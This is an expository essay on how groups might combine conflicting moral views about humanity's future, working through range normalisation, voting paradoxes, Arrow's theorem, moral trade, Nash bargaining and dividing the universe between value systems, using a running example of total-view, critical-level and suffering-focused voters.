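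To apply the method to a group, we replace one person's credence in each view with the share of people who hold it. There are several reasons to doubt that this works as well as it does for one person.

A person who makes a sacrifice for a view she thinks unlikely is acting on her own doubts, but the members of a group may have no such doubts. Suppose 2 per cent of people hold the total view, 98 per cent hold the person-affecting view, and everyone is certain. By the calculation above, the group should give up 0.1 per cent of its welfare to reduce the risk of extinction, because 2 × 99 is more than 98 × 1. Almost everyone would then be giving up welfare for something they are sure isn't worth the sacrifice.

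People can also gain by misreporting the strength of their preferences. If the suffering-focused voters convinced everyone that one of their points was worth 300 of anyone else's, None would win the raw sum. A person who is unsure about ethics has no reason to deceive herself like this and can adopt a scale that seems reasonable to her. A group has to agree on a scale, even though its members can work out which one would help them win.

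Normalisation limits exaggeration of this kind. Giving each voter equal influence also seems easier to defend morally than giving each theory equal influence, because having too little influence may be unfair to a person but does not harm a theory. However, normalisation makes the result depend on which options are available.

### Conflicting preferences within one person

The researcher Stuart Armstrong has applied range normalisation to conflicting views within a single person, whose values an AI is trying to work out. This person has never thought hard about population ethics. She has vague preferences for higher total happiness and for equality, and many judgements about whether particular lives from history, novels and films were good or bad. She also likes simple theories.

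The AI gives each of these a weight and predicts how she would respond to arguments. She accepts the logic of the mere addition argument but recoils from the Repugnant and Very Repugnant Conclusions. Armstrong lets the argument increase the weight on total happiness. The size of the increase depends on how much she values simplicity and how much weight total happiness already has compared with equality.

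For example, suppose the weights are 3 for totals, 2 for equality, 5 for her particular judgements and 1 for simplicity. Totals have three fifths of the weight they share with equality, so the argument adds 0.6 to their weight, making it 3.6. The AI then looks for futures that do well by all three standards. It would accept a little more inequality for a lot more happiness, but not a future that maximises one standard and does very badly by the others.

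Armstrong is reluctant to discard any preference completely, because he thinks disasters are more likely if an AI's goals are too simple. A commenter replied that complex goals can be dangerous too. If an AI adds up 1,000 weak preferences, and one is so badly defined that paperclips can score a million on it, the AI will make paperclips. Armstrong agreed, and suggested a rule that gives more influence to whichever preference is least satisfied.

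The weights mean little until the AI has put the preferences on a common scale. Armstrong scores each preference 1 if the person does everything possible to satisfy it, and 0 if she does everything possible to frustrate it. He says he knows of no better method, but doesn't claim that this one has good mathematical properties.

Wei Dai objected that the result depends on how powerful the person is. A person who could take over the universe could produce perhaps 8 billion times as much happiness as if they controlled only one person's share of it. For a preference that modest resources nearly satisfy, the extra power might increase satisfaction by a factor of only 2 or 100. The method divides each preference by its range, so giving the person more power makes each unit of happiness count for much less compared with their other preferences.

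Armstrong answered that the range should cover only what she could realistically do herself. Wei Dai pointed out that an AI would then attribute different values to two people who were identical except in their abilities. Armstrong accepted this, explaining that the range is meant to show how much her working for or against each preference would affect whether it is satisfied. The effect would be large if she were about to program a powerful AI. This explains what the method measures, but not why a person's abilities should affect how she would trade happiness against equality.

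Wei Dai's other objection was that the scales depend on when the AI sets them. Suppose one preference depends almost entirely on what happens in the next day, while another requires the person to do the same thing every day for ten years. If the AI sets the scales two days later, the first preference has almost no range left and the second may have none. Armstrong would therefore set the scales once and never revise them. Wei Dai thought people would almost certainly regret this, which suggested to him that something was wrong with the idea. Armstrong replied that the problem affects any method based on differences in what the future may bring.

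Groups face the same problem when new technology creates new options. Before anyone can settle space, the only futures available might be Small and None. Total-view and critical-level voters both give Small 1 and None 0, and Small wins by 0.75 to 0.25. Once Vast becomes possible, both groups compare Small and None with something much better or much worse, so the gap between the two shrinks to 0.088 for total-view voters and 0.009 for critical-level voters. Suffering-focused voters still put them a full point apart, and None now beats Small by 0.597 to 0.385.

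## Voting on each issue separately

A majority vote does not require measuring how strongly people feel. It is also arguably fair, which matters to anyone who expects moral disagreement to last. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the central challenge in choosing values for AI is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to identify the true moral principles.

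Suppose the voters in the running example compare the futures two at a time.

| Contest | Result | Who is in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vast or Small | Vast, 65 to 35 | Total-view and suffering-focused voters |
| Small or None | Small, 75 to 25 | Total-view and critical-level voters |
| None or Vast | None, 60 to 40 | Critical-level and suffering-focused voters |

Each of these would be a landslide in an ordinary election, but together they form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785 that this can happen even when every voter's own ranking is consistent.

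Majority votes can form a cycle even when every majority is large. If 100 futures are arranged in a circle, and each of 100 voters ranks a different future first and the rest in clockwise order, then every future beats the next one clockwise by 99 votes to 1.

A cycle also gives power to whoever decides the order of voting. If voters compare two of the three futures and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. So a chairperson who wants None only has to hold the vote between Vast and Small first.

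### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. He considered rules that combine people's rankings of the options into a collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that no such rule can meet all five of his conditions if there are more than two options.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that gives it up |
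|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have | Majority voting, used only where people's rankings fit a suitable pattern |
| Social ordering | The result compares all the options and has no cycles | Majority voting, used everywhere |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher | A ranking fixed in advance by tradition |
| Non-dictatorship | There is nobody whose preferences always prevail | Letting one person decide |
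| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a person's ranking |

Few people would accept a dictator or a fixed ranking, although Sen's conflict between liberty and unanimity gives some reason to question the Pareto condition. Most attempts to avoid the theorem's conclusion drop one of the other three conditions.

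The best-known suitable pattern is single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then produces no cycles, provided the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by where their favourites fall on the line.

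Ordered by population, the futures are None, Small, and Vast. The total-view and critical-level voters fit the pattern, but the suffering-focused voters don't, because they rank Small last. No other order works either, because the pattern requires that no voter rank the middle future last, and each future comes last for one of the groups.

But if Vast contained 200 million miserable people instead of 10 million, the suffering-focused voters would prefer Small to Vast. Small would then beat Vast by 60 to 40 and None by 75 to 25. The voters would still disagree about what makes a future good, but majority voting would give a coherent ranking. The encyclopedia cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern, so reflection could make a collective judgement possible even if people still disagree.

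Relaxing the second condition, so that strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, achieves less. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that there would then be a group of people whose unanimous preferences always prevail, and that each member could stop any option from ranking above one they prefer to it. If this group included one voter of each kind, no future would rank above any other.

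### Different rules, different winners

Many voting rules avoid cycles by giving up independence. Plurality voting counts only first choices, so Vast wins with 40 per cent. With three options, the simplest form of the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last.

| Rule | Vast | Small | None | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 40% | 35% | 25% | Vast |
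| Borda count (average points) | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.85 | Small |

Small wins the Borda count because three quarters of the voters rank it first or second. But if None became impossible, Vast would beat Small by 65 to 35. The choice between Small and Vast therefore depends on whether None is on the ballot, even though None comes last.

The Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If a quarter of the total-view voters pretended to prefer None to Small, Small's average would fall to 1.00 and Vast would win. If all of them did so, None, the result they like least, would win with 1.25. Jean-Charles de Borda, the contemporary of Condorcet for whom the rule is named, reportedly answered this objection by saying that his scheme was meant for honest people.

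Another approach is to ask voters for grades instead of rankings and choose the future with the highest median grade. This satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions. Suppose the voters grade the futures as follows:

| View | Share of voters | Small | Vast | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 40% | Good | Excellent | Poor |
| Critical-level | 35% | Excellent | Terrible | Acceptable |
| Suffering-focused | 25% | Terrible | Poor | Good |
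| Median | | Good | Poor | Acceptable |

Small wins, but the result depends on what people mean by the grades. Total-view voters think Small contains less than a tenth of the value of Vast. If they called Small "poor" and None "terrible", their ranking would be the same, but None would win. The method requires voters to mean the same thing by each grade, which is hard to arrange when they disagree about whether a life at +1 is good. If people's standards can vary widely, their grades provide no more information than rankings do, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies again.

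### Twenty issues

The future raises many questions besides population size, such as whether to allow uploading or to intervene in wild nature. Suppose people vote on 20 yes-or-no questions, 90 per cent hold the majority view on each, and each person's answers are statistically independent. Then about 12 per cent of people (0.9²⁰) would agree with all 20 results. With seven questions, more than half would disagree with at least one result.

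In practice, people's answers are correlated. If the same 10 per cent of people dissent on every question, the other 90 per cent agree with the whole package. If the dissent is spread as evenly as possible, everybody dissents on exactly two questions and nobody agrees with the whole package. In an intermediate case, 80 per cent of people hold the majority view 95 per cent of the time, and the rest hold it 70 per cent of the time. Average agreement per question is still 90 per cent, and about 29 per cent of people agree with the whole package.

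Correlation therefore raises support for the package by concentrating the losses on fewer people. The average person gets their way on 18 of the 20 questions in all these cases, but in the first case a tenth of the population loses on all of them. It may be reasonable to accept losing on two questions as part of living with other people, but losing on all 20 is a serious grievance.

### When most people lose most of the time

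In *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that most voters can lose on most issues even when the majority wins every vote. The votes below are modelled on an example about household decisions in the online mathematics magazine Plus.

| Voter | Settle space? | Allow uploading? | Manage wild nature? | Times on the losing side |
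|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| D | No | No | No | 0 |
| E | No | No | No | 0 |
| Result | No, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 | |

Three of the five voters lose on two of the three issues. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) suggests choosing, from the packages that a majority supports, the one closest to the issue-by-issue result. Here, changing any one answer to yes is enough. If the group chose to settle space but rejected the other two proposals, everyone except A would agree with two of the three decisions. But the 3 to 2 majority against settling space would lose.

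The mathematician Carl Wagner proved that Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the vote. His *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (1984) gives a more general limit. It implies that if the winning side averages 90 per cent, no more than 20 per cent of people can lose on more than half the issues, however their answers are correlated. The paradox is also impossible if every pair of voters disagrees on fewer than about 41 per cent of the issues, according to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023).

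Large majorities thus prevent most people from losing on most issues, but the collective choices can still be inconsistent. In the contests between Small, Vast and None, every voter wins twice and loses once, yet the results form a cycle.

### Judgements that depend on each other

Votes can also contradict each other when the questions are logically connected. Suppose three people agree that humanity should settle other planets if and only if the settlers would have good lives and settlement would not spread severe suffering.

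| Voter | Good lives for settlers? | No spread of severe suffering? | Settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for settling and rejects the conclusion. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call it the discursive dilemma. In another of their examples, workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for doing so, yet every worker rejects the sacrifice because each rejects a different reason.

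List and Pettit prove that no procedure can solve the problem in general if it meets three conditions:

- *Universal domain.* It works for any combination of rational individual judgements.
- *Anonymity.* It makes no difference who holds which judgements.
- *Systematicity.* The collective answer to each question depends only on people's answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

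Any procedure that meets these conditions will sometimes produce a collective judgement that contradicts itself, leaves a question unanswered, or omits a conclusion that follows from the rest.

Arrhenius's impossibility theorem shows how this could happen in population ethics. Suppose there are five equal groups of people, and each group rejects a different one of his five conditions and accepts the other four. Each group's views are consistent, and 80 per cent of people accept each condition. All five conditions would therefore win a majority vote, although no axiology can satisfy all five together.

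One solution is to vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows from them. This gives up systematicity, and it requires agreement about which claims are the premises. For example, someone who starts from the steps of the mere addition argument will accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but others may start by rejecting that conclusion and decide that one of the steps is false.

Another way to avoid inconsistent majority judgements is to restrict the judgements people may hold. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting is consistent if people can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on everything. The five groups can't line up like this because each is the only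 group that rejects its condition, so each would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

### Packages that nobody chose

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes a similar problem that can arise even when the questions are logically unconnected. Suppose three voters vote separately on three expensive projects, and each voter wants a different two of them. All three projects pass by 2 votes to 1, even though nobody voted for all three.

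Brams and colleagues looked for the paradox in about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, where voters faced 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. Eleven propositions won majorities in the county, but no voter chose the winning answer on all 28. This isn't surprising, since there were more than 268 million possible combinations of yes and no. The most common ballots were blank on every proposition (1.75 per cent) or were marked no on every one (1.72 per cent).

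Three of the propositions, all about borrowing money for the environment, are more informative because they allow only eight combinations of yes and no. About 26 per cent of voters said yes to all three, and 25 per cent said no to all three. The winning combination was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6 per cent had chosen. Most voters may still have preferred it to the alternatives, since a ballot records only their answer to each question, not how they would rank the combinations.

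A majority cycle is a special case of the same paradox. If we ask the voters in the running example whether Vast is better than Small, Small better than None, and None better than Vast, a majority answers yes to each question. No voter answers yes to all three, because a voter who did would have preferences that form a cycle.

Brams and colleagues discuss a probable case from the US House of Representatives in 1846. Members could fund a territorial settlement with Mexico, fund it but ban slavery in any land acquired, or do nothing. According to a later reconstruction of their preferences, funding with the ban beat funding without it by 93 to 79. Funding without the ban beat doing nothing by about three to one, and doing nothing beat funding with the ban by 107 to 65.

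### When one answer depends on another

Voting on each issue separately works best when people's preferences are separable, meaning that what they want on one issue doesn't depend on what happens on the others. Preferences about the future often aren't separable. The critical-level voters would regret a population of 10 trillion at +1 but be delighted by the same population at +90, so they can't say whether they want a large population without knowing how well off people will be.

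For example, suppose 40 per cent of voters want a large population only if suffering is abolished. Their first choice is a large population without suffering, and their last choice is a large population with it. Another 30 per cent want a large population but oppose the programme to abolish suffering, perhaps because it would alter everyone's brain. The remaining 30 per cent want a small population and also oppose the programme.

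If everyone votes for the parts of their favourite package, a large population wins by 70 to 30 and the programme loses by 60 to 40. The result is a large population with suffering, the worst outcome for the biggest group. Seventy per cent of the voters would have preferred a small population with suffering.

Voting on the programme first would help, because after it failed, the first group would vote for a small population. But this only works if someone knows which question the others depend on, and that may differ from person to person.

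Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker note in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?* that referendums normally allow only a yes or no on each proposition. They have suggested letting people vote on packages, each containing an answer to every proposition, by approving as many as they like or by ranking them. They admit that ranking more than about eight would be a burden, and 20 yes-or-no questions produce 1,048,576 packages. If people ranked the packages, Arrow's theorem would also apply again, with each package as an option.

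### Requiring larger majorities

A high enough threshold prevents contradictions. If voters accept a comparison between two futures only when more than two thirds of them agree with it, a cycle of three futures would need three such majorities. Fewer than a third of the voters could reject each comparison, so at least one voter would have to accept all three and have cyclical preferences. List and Pettit report that, for k propositions, the threshold must be more than (k - 1)/k, which is 80 per cent for Arrhenius's five conditions and 95 per cent for 20 connected claims.

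However, this method leaves many questions unanswered. In the running example, only the judgement that Small is better than None passes the two-thirds test. If exactly 80 per cent of people accept each of Arrhenius's conditions, none of them passes.

When people have to act anyway, an unanswered question leaves the default in place. Suppose moving away from the default requires a two-thirds majority.

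| What happens if nobody acts | Support for each alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Vast 65%, None 25% | Small |
| Vast | None 60%, Small 35% | Vast |
| None | Small 75%, Vast 40% | Small |

If Vast is the default, it stays in place even though 60 per cent of voters would rather have no future people. CEV has a similar bias when it requires more agreement to bring about a future than to prevent one.

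It is often unclear what counts as inaction. Suppose 60 per cent of people want to settle space and 40 per cent don't. A two-thirds rule blocks settlement if it needs permission, but protects it if it is legal unless people ban it. The threshold could depend on how hard a decision is to reverse, but Vast and None might both be irreversible, and so might a delay that allowed one of them to happen.

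### Letting people spend votes where they care most

A simple majority vote gives mild and strong preferences the same weight. Under storable votes, each person gets one vote per question but can save votes from some questions to use on others. Suppose A in the Anscombe example puts all three votes on allowing uploading, B puts three on managing wild nature, and C puts three on settling space, while D and E spread theirs evenly. All three proposals then pass by 3 to 2. A, B and C each get their way on two of the three issues, including the one they care about most, but nobody now gets their way on all three.

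*Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) extends Wagner's result to ballots where people give issues different weights. If the average weighted majority is at least three quarters, Anscombe's paradox can't occur.

Storable votes can give small groups a lot of power. If 100 people each have 20 votes to use across 20 questions, five of them can outvote the other 95 on one question by putting all their votes on it, provided the others spread theirs evenly. Quadratic voting limits this by requiring more credits for each extra vote on a question. Everyone gets the same number of credits, and casting v votes takes v² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit and ten votes take 100. If everyone has 100 credits and the others again spread theirs evenly, a group needs 19 people to outvote the other 81.

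People are meant to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose the voters in the running example do this for the three pairwise contests, using the gaps between their range-normalised scores. The table shows how many votes each person casts, rounded to one decimal place.

| Contest | Total | Critical-level | Suffering-focused | Lead per 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast or Small | 6.7 for Vast | 7.1 for Small | 6.7 for Vast | Vast by 187 |
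| Vast or None | 7.4 for Vast | 7.0 for None | 0.7 for None | Vast by 30 |
| None or Small | 0.7 for Small | 0.1 for Small | 7.4 for None | None by 157 |

There is no longer a cycle. Vast leads None by 30 and None leads Small by 157, which add up to Vast's lead of 187 over Small. Leads always add up this way if each person's votes match the gaps between options on a single scale, because the method is then a form of summing preferences by strength, normalised by giving everyone an equal budget.

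Like other forms of normalisation, it therefore depends on which options are available, so whoever writes the ballot can change the result by adding or removing questions. The person who wants a large population only if suffering is abolished can spend more credits on either question, but she still can't make one answer depend on the other.

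## Dividing the future and trading between value systems

Storable and quadratic votes already allow a kind of trade, since people can give up influence over one question to gain influence over another. Groups could go further and stop looking for a shared ranking of futures. Each would keep its own view of which futures are good and accept any deal it preferred to no deal.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to such charities. He doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty.

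Paul's small inconvenience now brings in several hundred dollars a year for the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles the amount of animal suffering she prevents. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views.

Even direct opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The deal can still work if each thinks their own campaign spends money twice as well as the other. Rebecca would then see the original plan as equivalent to a $500 donation to her campaign, so she should agree if she values a dollar for Oxfam more than 25 cents for her campaign.

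Victoria needs to know that Paul isn't secretly eating meat. Occasional checks can help, as can a deposit he forfeits if he cheats. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Ord thinks contract law can't help with this, because even Paul may not know what he would have done without the deal. People could also exploit such deals by starting to eat meat in the hope that someone will pay them to stop.

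### The Nash bargaining solution

Often there are several deals that everyone prefers to no deal, and the parties disagree about which is best. The standard solution in economics comes from the mathematician John Nash. It selects the option a with the highest value of

(u₁(a) - d₁)^w₁ × (u₂(a) - d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ(a) - dₙ)^wₙ

Here u₁(a) is the first party's utility from option a, d₁ is its utility if there is no deal, and w₁ is its bargaining weight. Each bracket is one party's gain from the deal. An option doesn't qualify if it leaves any party worse off than no deal. The usual version leaves out the weights and treats all parties equally.

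*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives an example with two parties who each get 0 without a deal. The table adds a coin toss for comparison.

| Option | First party | Second party | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Option B wins, although it is nobody's favourite. If the weights add up to 1, it also wins whenever the first party's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. If that weight is 0.9, the solution is a gamble with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B, which gives the first party 0.9 and the second about 0.23.

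Multiplying one party's utilities by a million doesn't change which option wins, because it raises every option's product by the same factor. The formula therefore avoids the problem of normalisation. But the result depends heavily on what happens without a deal, because a party with little to gain from agreement can hold out for more.

### The moral parliament

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the formula to one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the parties, each weighted by the person's credence in it. Since theories don't negotiate, it is unclear what "no deal" means. It could be the worst available result for each theory, or a lottery that picks each theory's top-ranked option with a probability equal to that theory's weight.

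The moral parliament is a related idea. Bostrom suggested it in 2006, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets it out in detail. Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to a person's credence in that theory. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote. A 90 per cent majority therefore has a reason to offer the other 10 per cent a compromise, since it would otherwise expect a 10 per cent chance of losing.

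The person then chooses the option with the most votes, so an unpopular option can't win by luck. This works only because the delegates are imaginary. Real voters would notice that no lottery was held, so a real group would have to hold one. A tiny faction that wanted something terrible could then demand large concessions, as in Cederborg's example of the 1 per cent who want to create a hell.

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) considers a version in which each theory gets a share of the person's resources and then bargains with the others. For a group, this would mean dividing up the future and then trading.

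Bargaining works best when it covers several issues at once. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny finds total utilitarianism and common-sense morality equally plausible. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of extinction or to help local homeless people. The table gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

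| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, -10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | -9, -9 | -10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as separate questions, under the formula she should toss a coin for each, and both theories score 0 on average. If she treats them as one question, she should let two die and reduce extinction risk, which follows each theory on the issue that is more important under that theory.

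Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a problem, because the answer depends on how many decisions Jenny considers together and nobody can consider all of them at once. They also object that the formula can treat a gamble as equal to a compromise. For example, a donor torn equally between helping the poor and helping animals could split the money or toss a coin to decide which cause gets all of it. If each cause benefits in proportion to the money it gets, the formula rates the two options equally, but most people who want to split the money probably wouldn't. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected moral value.

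### Sharing out the galaxies

Forethought's essay, which expresses doubt that reflection will bring agreement, applies moral trade to space. Suppose most people have common-sense views and could get nearly everything they want from one galaxy, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much welfare as possible. The majority could make the Milky Way a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians could take every other galaxy within reach. If there were a billion reachable galaxies, the utilitarians would give up only a billionth of what they could have.

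The deal works because the majority has little use for a second galaxy. If both groups instead always valued twice the resources twice as much, splitting the galaxies evenly would give each group half the value it would get from having them all, and neither could gain a galaxy without the other losing one. Having similar values doesn't necessarily help groups trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Annie and Bob, who both value worship but believe in different gods. Either would probably gain more from trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, than from trading with the other.

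Two groups that always want more can still gain from trade if the same resources can serve both. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might share a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely if each group wants something very specific.

Common-sense views may also become harder to satisfy as people get richer. Once people have all they need, they may want things they can never have enough of, such as collecting galaxies or building shrines to themselves. The essay notes that billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if 1 person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists will make up about 1 in 100 of the people whose wants grow in proportion to their resources.

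The success of trade also depends on whether a view adds goods and bads together before limiting their value. Suppose a view limits value to between -100 and 100, and a future contains 1,000 units of good and 200 units of bad. If the limits apply to the net total, the future scores 100, the highest possible. If they apply to goods and bads separately, it scores 100 - 100 = 0, and no amount of extra good can improve it. If goods are still capped separately but bads have no limit, it scores 100 - 200 = -100. People who count goods and bads separately therefore need a deal that prevents nearly all the bad, including in other people's galaxies.

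Finally, someone has to enforce the agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and find good deals with very little effort. But even an unbreakable contract wouldn't show what the parties would have done without it.

### Threats

Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

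Threats do the most damage if bad things matter more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. Suppose a unit of resources used to cause misery does 100 times as much harm as a unit used to create happiness does good. Using 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats would then cancel out everything achieved with the other 99 per cent. Threats that nobody carries out matter too, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to people who do.

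MacAskill and Moorhouse think the groups might not agree on a stable legal system that prevented threats. They admit they haven't studied the subject closely. Little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

The table summarises their view of when trade would achieve most of the value that is possible.

| The correct view | If some threats are carried out | If nobody carries out threats |
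|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, and goods and bads count together | Likely, unless bads weigh heavily | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has no upper limit | Unlikely, unless other groups want compatible things | Unlikely, unless other groups want compatible things |

The essay places more hope in trade than in agreement, but warns that threats could make these futures worse than extinction. MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some of the essay's arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and closer analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent. The essay recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires some sacrifice, and reserving a small share of resources for views that are easy to satisfy.

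One critic objects that trade matters only when some but not all people hold correct moral views and those who do have significant power. The objection is fair if the aim is to achieve what is truly best, but groups that only want more of what they value can gain from trade even if none of them is right. The same critic reads the essay as a reason to doubt that the future will be good on balance.

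### Dividing the future in the running example

If Small, Vast and None are the only options, bargaining doesn't help. If the default, which is what happens without a deal, is None, the suffering-focused voters already have their favourite, so they will refuse any deal. The total-view voters would do the same if the default were Vast, and the critical-level voters if it were Small. The default could also be a lottery that gives each group its favourite with a probability equal to its share of the voters. But any other lottery over the three futures that was better for one group would be worse for another.

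The Nash formula can give a different result if it measures each group's gains from its worst future. With the groups' shares as weights, the result is a lottery with a 52 per cent chance of Vast and a 48 per cent chance of None. Small has no chance because the critical-level voters consider None almost as good, and the suffering-focused voters much prefer None. Few people would call this a compromise, since humanity would either fill the universe or end.

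Dividing space between the groups adds new options. Suppose each group gets a share of the reachable universe equal to its share of the voters. Vast needs the whole universe, but Small fits in any region. The total-view voters create 40 per cent of Vast in their region, the critical-level voters create Small in theirs, and the suffering-focused voters leave theirs empty. The scores below are in billions.

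| View | Best of the three futures | Worst of the three futures | Division, counting only own region | Division, counting every region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,999 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,882 |
| Critical-level (level 10) | 782 | -90,001 | 782 | -35,218 |
| Strict suffering-focused | 0 | -9 | 0 | -9.4 |

If people care only about their own region, two groups get everything they want and the total-view voters get 40 per cent. Division would suit somebody who wants their religion or a community of unenhanced humans to survive somewhere and has no external preferences about the other regions.

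The three groups care about what happens in the other regions. The critical-level voters count each of the 4 trillion lives at +1 as a loss of 9, however far away it is, and they would prefer None to this division. The suffering-focused voters consider the division worse than any of the original futures, because it includes all the misery in Small and some of that in Vast.

Trade can solve the suffering-focused voters' problem. They could give their whole region to the other groups in return for a promise that nobody will have a life below zero. They would then score 0, the best possible score on their view. The other groups would gain space, and they also think misery is bad. Like the people in the Milky Way, the suffering-focused voters want something that takes few resources to provide.

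A deal between the total-view and critical-level voters is harder to make. Suppose the total-view region could support 250 billion people at +14 instead of 4 trillion at +1. The region's score would fall from 4,000 to 3,500 on the total view, but rise from about -36,000 to 1,000 on the critical-level view. The critical-level voters could compensate the total-view voters by giving them about 6 per cent of the universe to support more people at +14.

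If the region could support only 50 billion people at +14, its total-view score would fall to 700. The critical-level voters' whole region, used in the same way, would add only about 610, so by trading it they could prevent only a small share of the lives at +1. They would also be easy to threaten, because anyone able to create huge numbers of barely good lives could demand resources in exchange for not creating them, even without ever having wanted to.

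### Starting shares and people who are not there

If each group's gains are proportional to the space it gets, and it would get nothing without a deal, the Nash formula gives each group a share equal to its weight. The choice of weights therefore determines the result.

Weighting groups by headcount treats people equally, but it rewards anyone who can copy themselves, as Wei Dai's villain does. If groups were weighted by wealth instead, copying alone would not increase a person's share. People who care about the distant future may also save more and so gain influence over time. But if the suffering-focused quarter of voters owned only 5 per cent of the wealth, they would have much less to offer in return for an end to misery.

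Weighting groups by power might make the agreement more stable, since nobody could do better by fighting. It would also reward people for being able to harm others, which makes threats profitable. Forethought adds that if only a few people hold power, the correct moral view is less likely to be among those represented. Weighting groups by their number of members on a fixed date seems the fairest of the three options, but it will last only if powerful people accept it or others can make them comply.

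A deal can also harm people who take no part in it. Ord points out that moral trade is sure to improve things only in the view of the people who trade. He thinks it is very unlikely to do more harm than good if people of all views take part, but people who don't exist yet can't.

The Nash formula compares each person's welfare with and without the deal, so it can't include people who would not exist without it. If we counted non-existence as zero and gave everyone equal weight, the 10 trillion happy people in Vast would easily outweigh everyone alive today.

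The bargain could protect future people instead of giving them a share. Gloor's minimal morality suggests a rule that no group may create people who will regret being born, or give the people it creates much worse lives than it easily could. This would forbid creating miserable people to carry out a threat. The bargain could also let people leave the region they were born in. But in the divided universe, 4 trillion people at +1 might want to move to a region where nearly everyone is at +90, and that region's founders agreed to the division partly to keep its population small.

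## Leaving the judgement incomplete or postponing it

Voting, summing and bargaining are ways of deciding now between all the available futures. Two less demanding proposals are to accept a ranking that doesn't compare every pair of futures, and to postpone the largest choices until people know more.

### Ranking only what everyone agrees on

A partial order is a ranking that can leave some pairs of options unranked. If one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first must still be better than the third, so the ranking contains no cycles. Groups that disagree can form a partial order by ranking one future above another only if every group prefers it. A person who is unsure about ethics could apply the same unanimity rule to all the axiologies she finds reasonable.

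Requiring unanimity leaves every pair among Small, Vast and None unranked, because the groups disagree about each pair. This avoids cycles only because it makes no comparisons.

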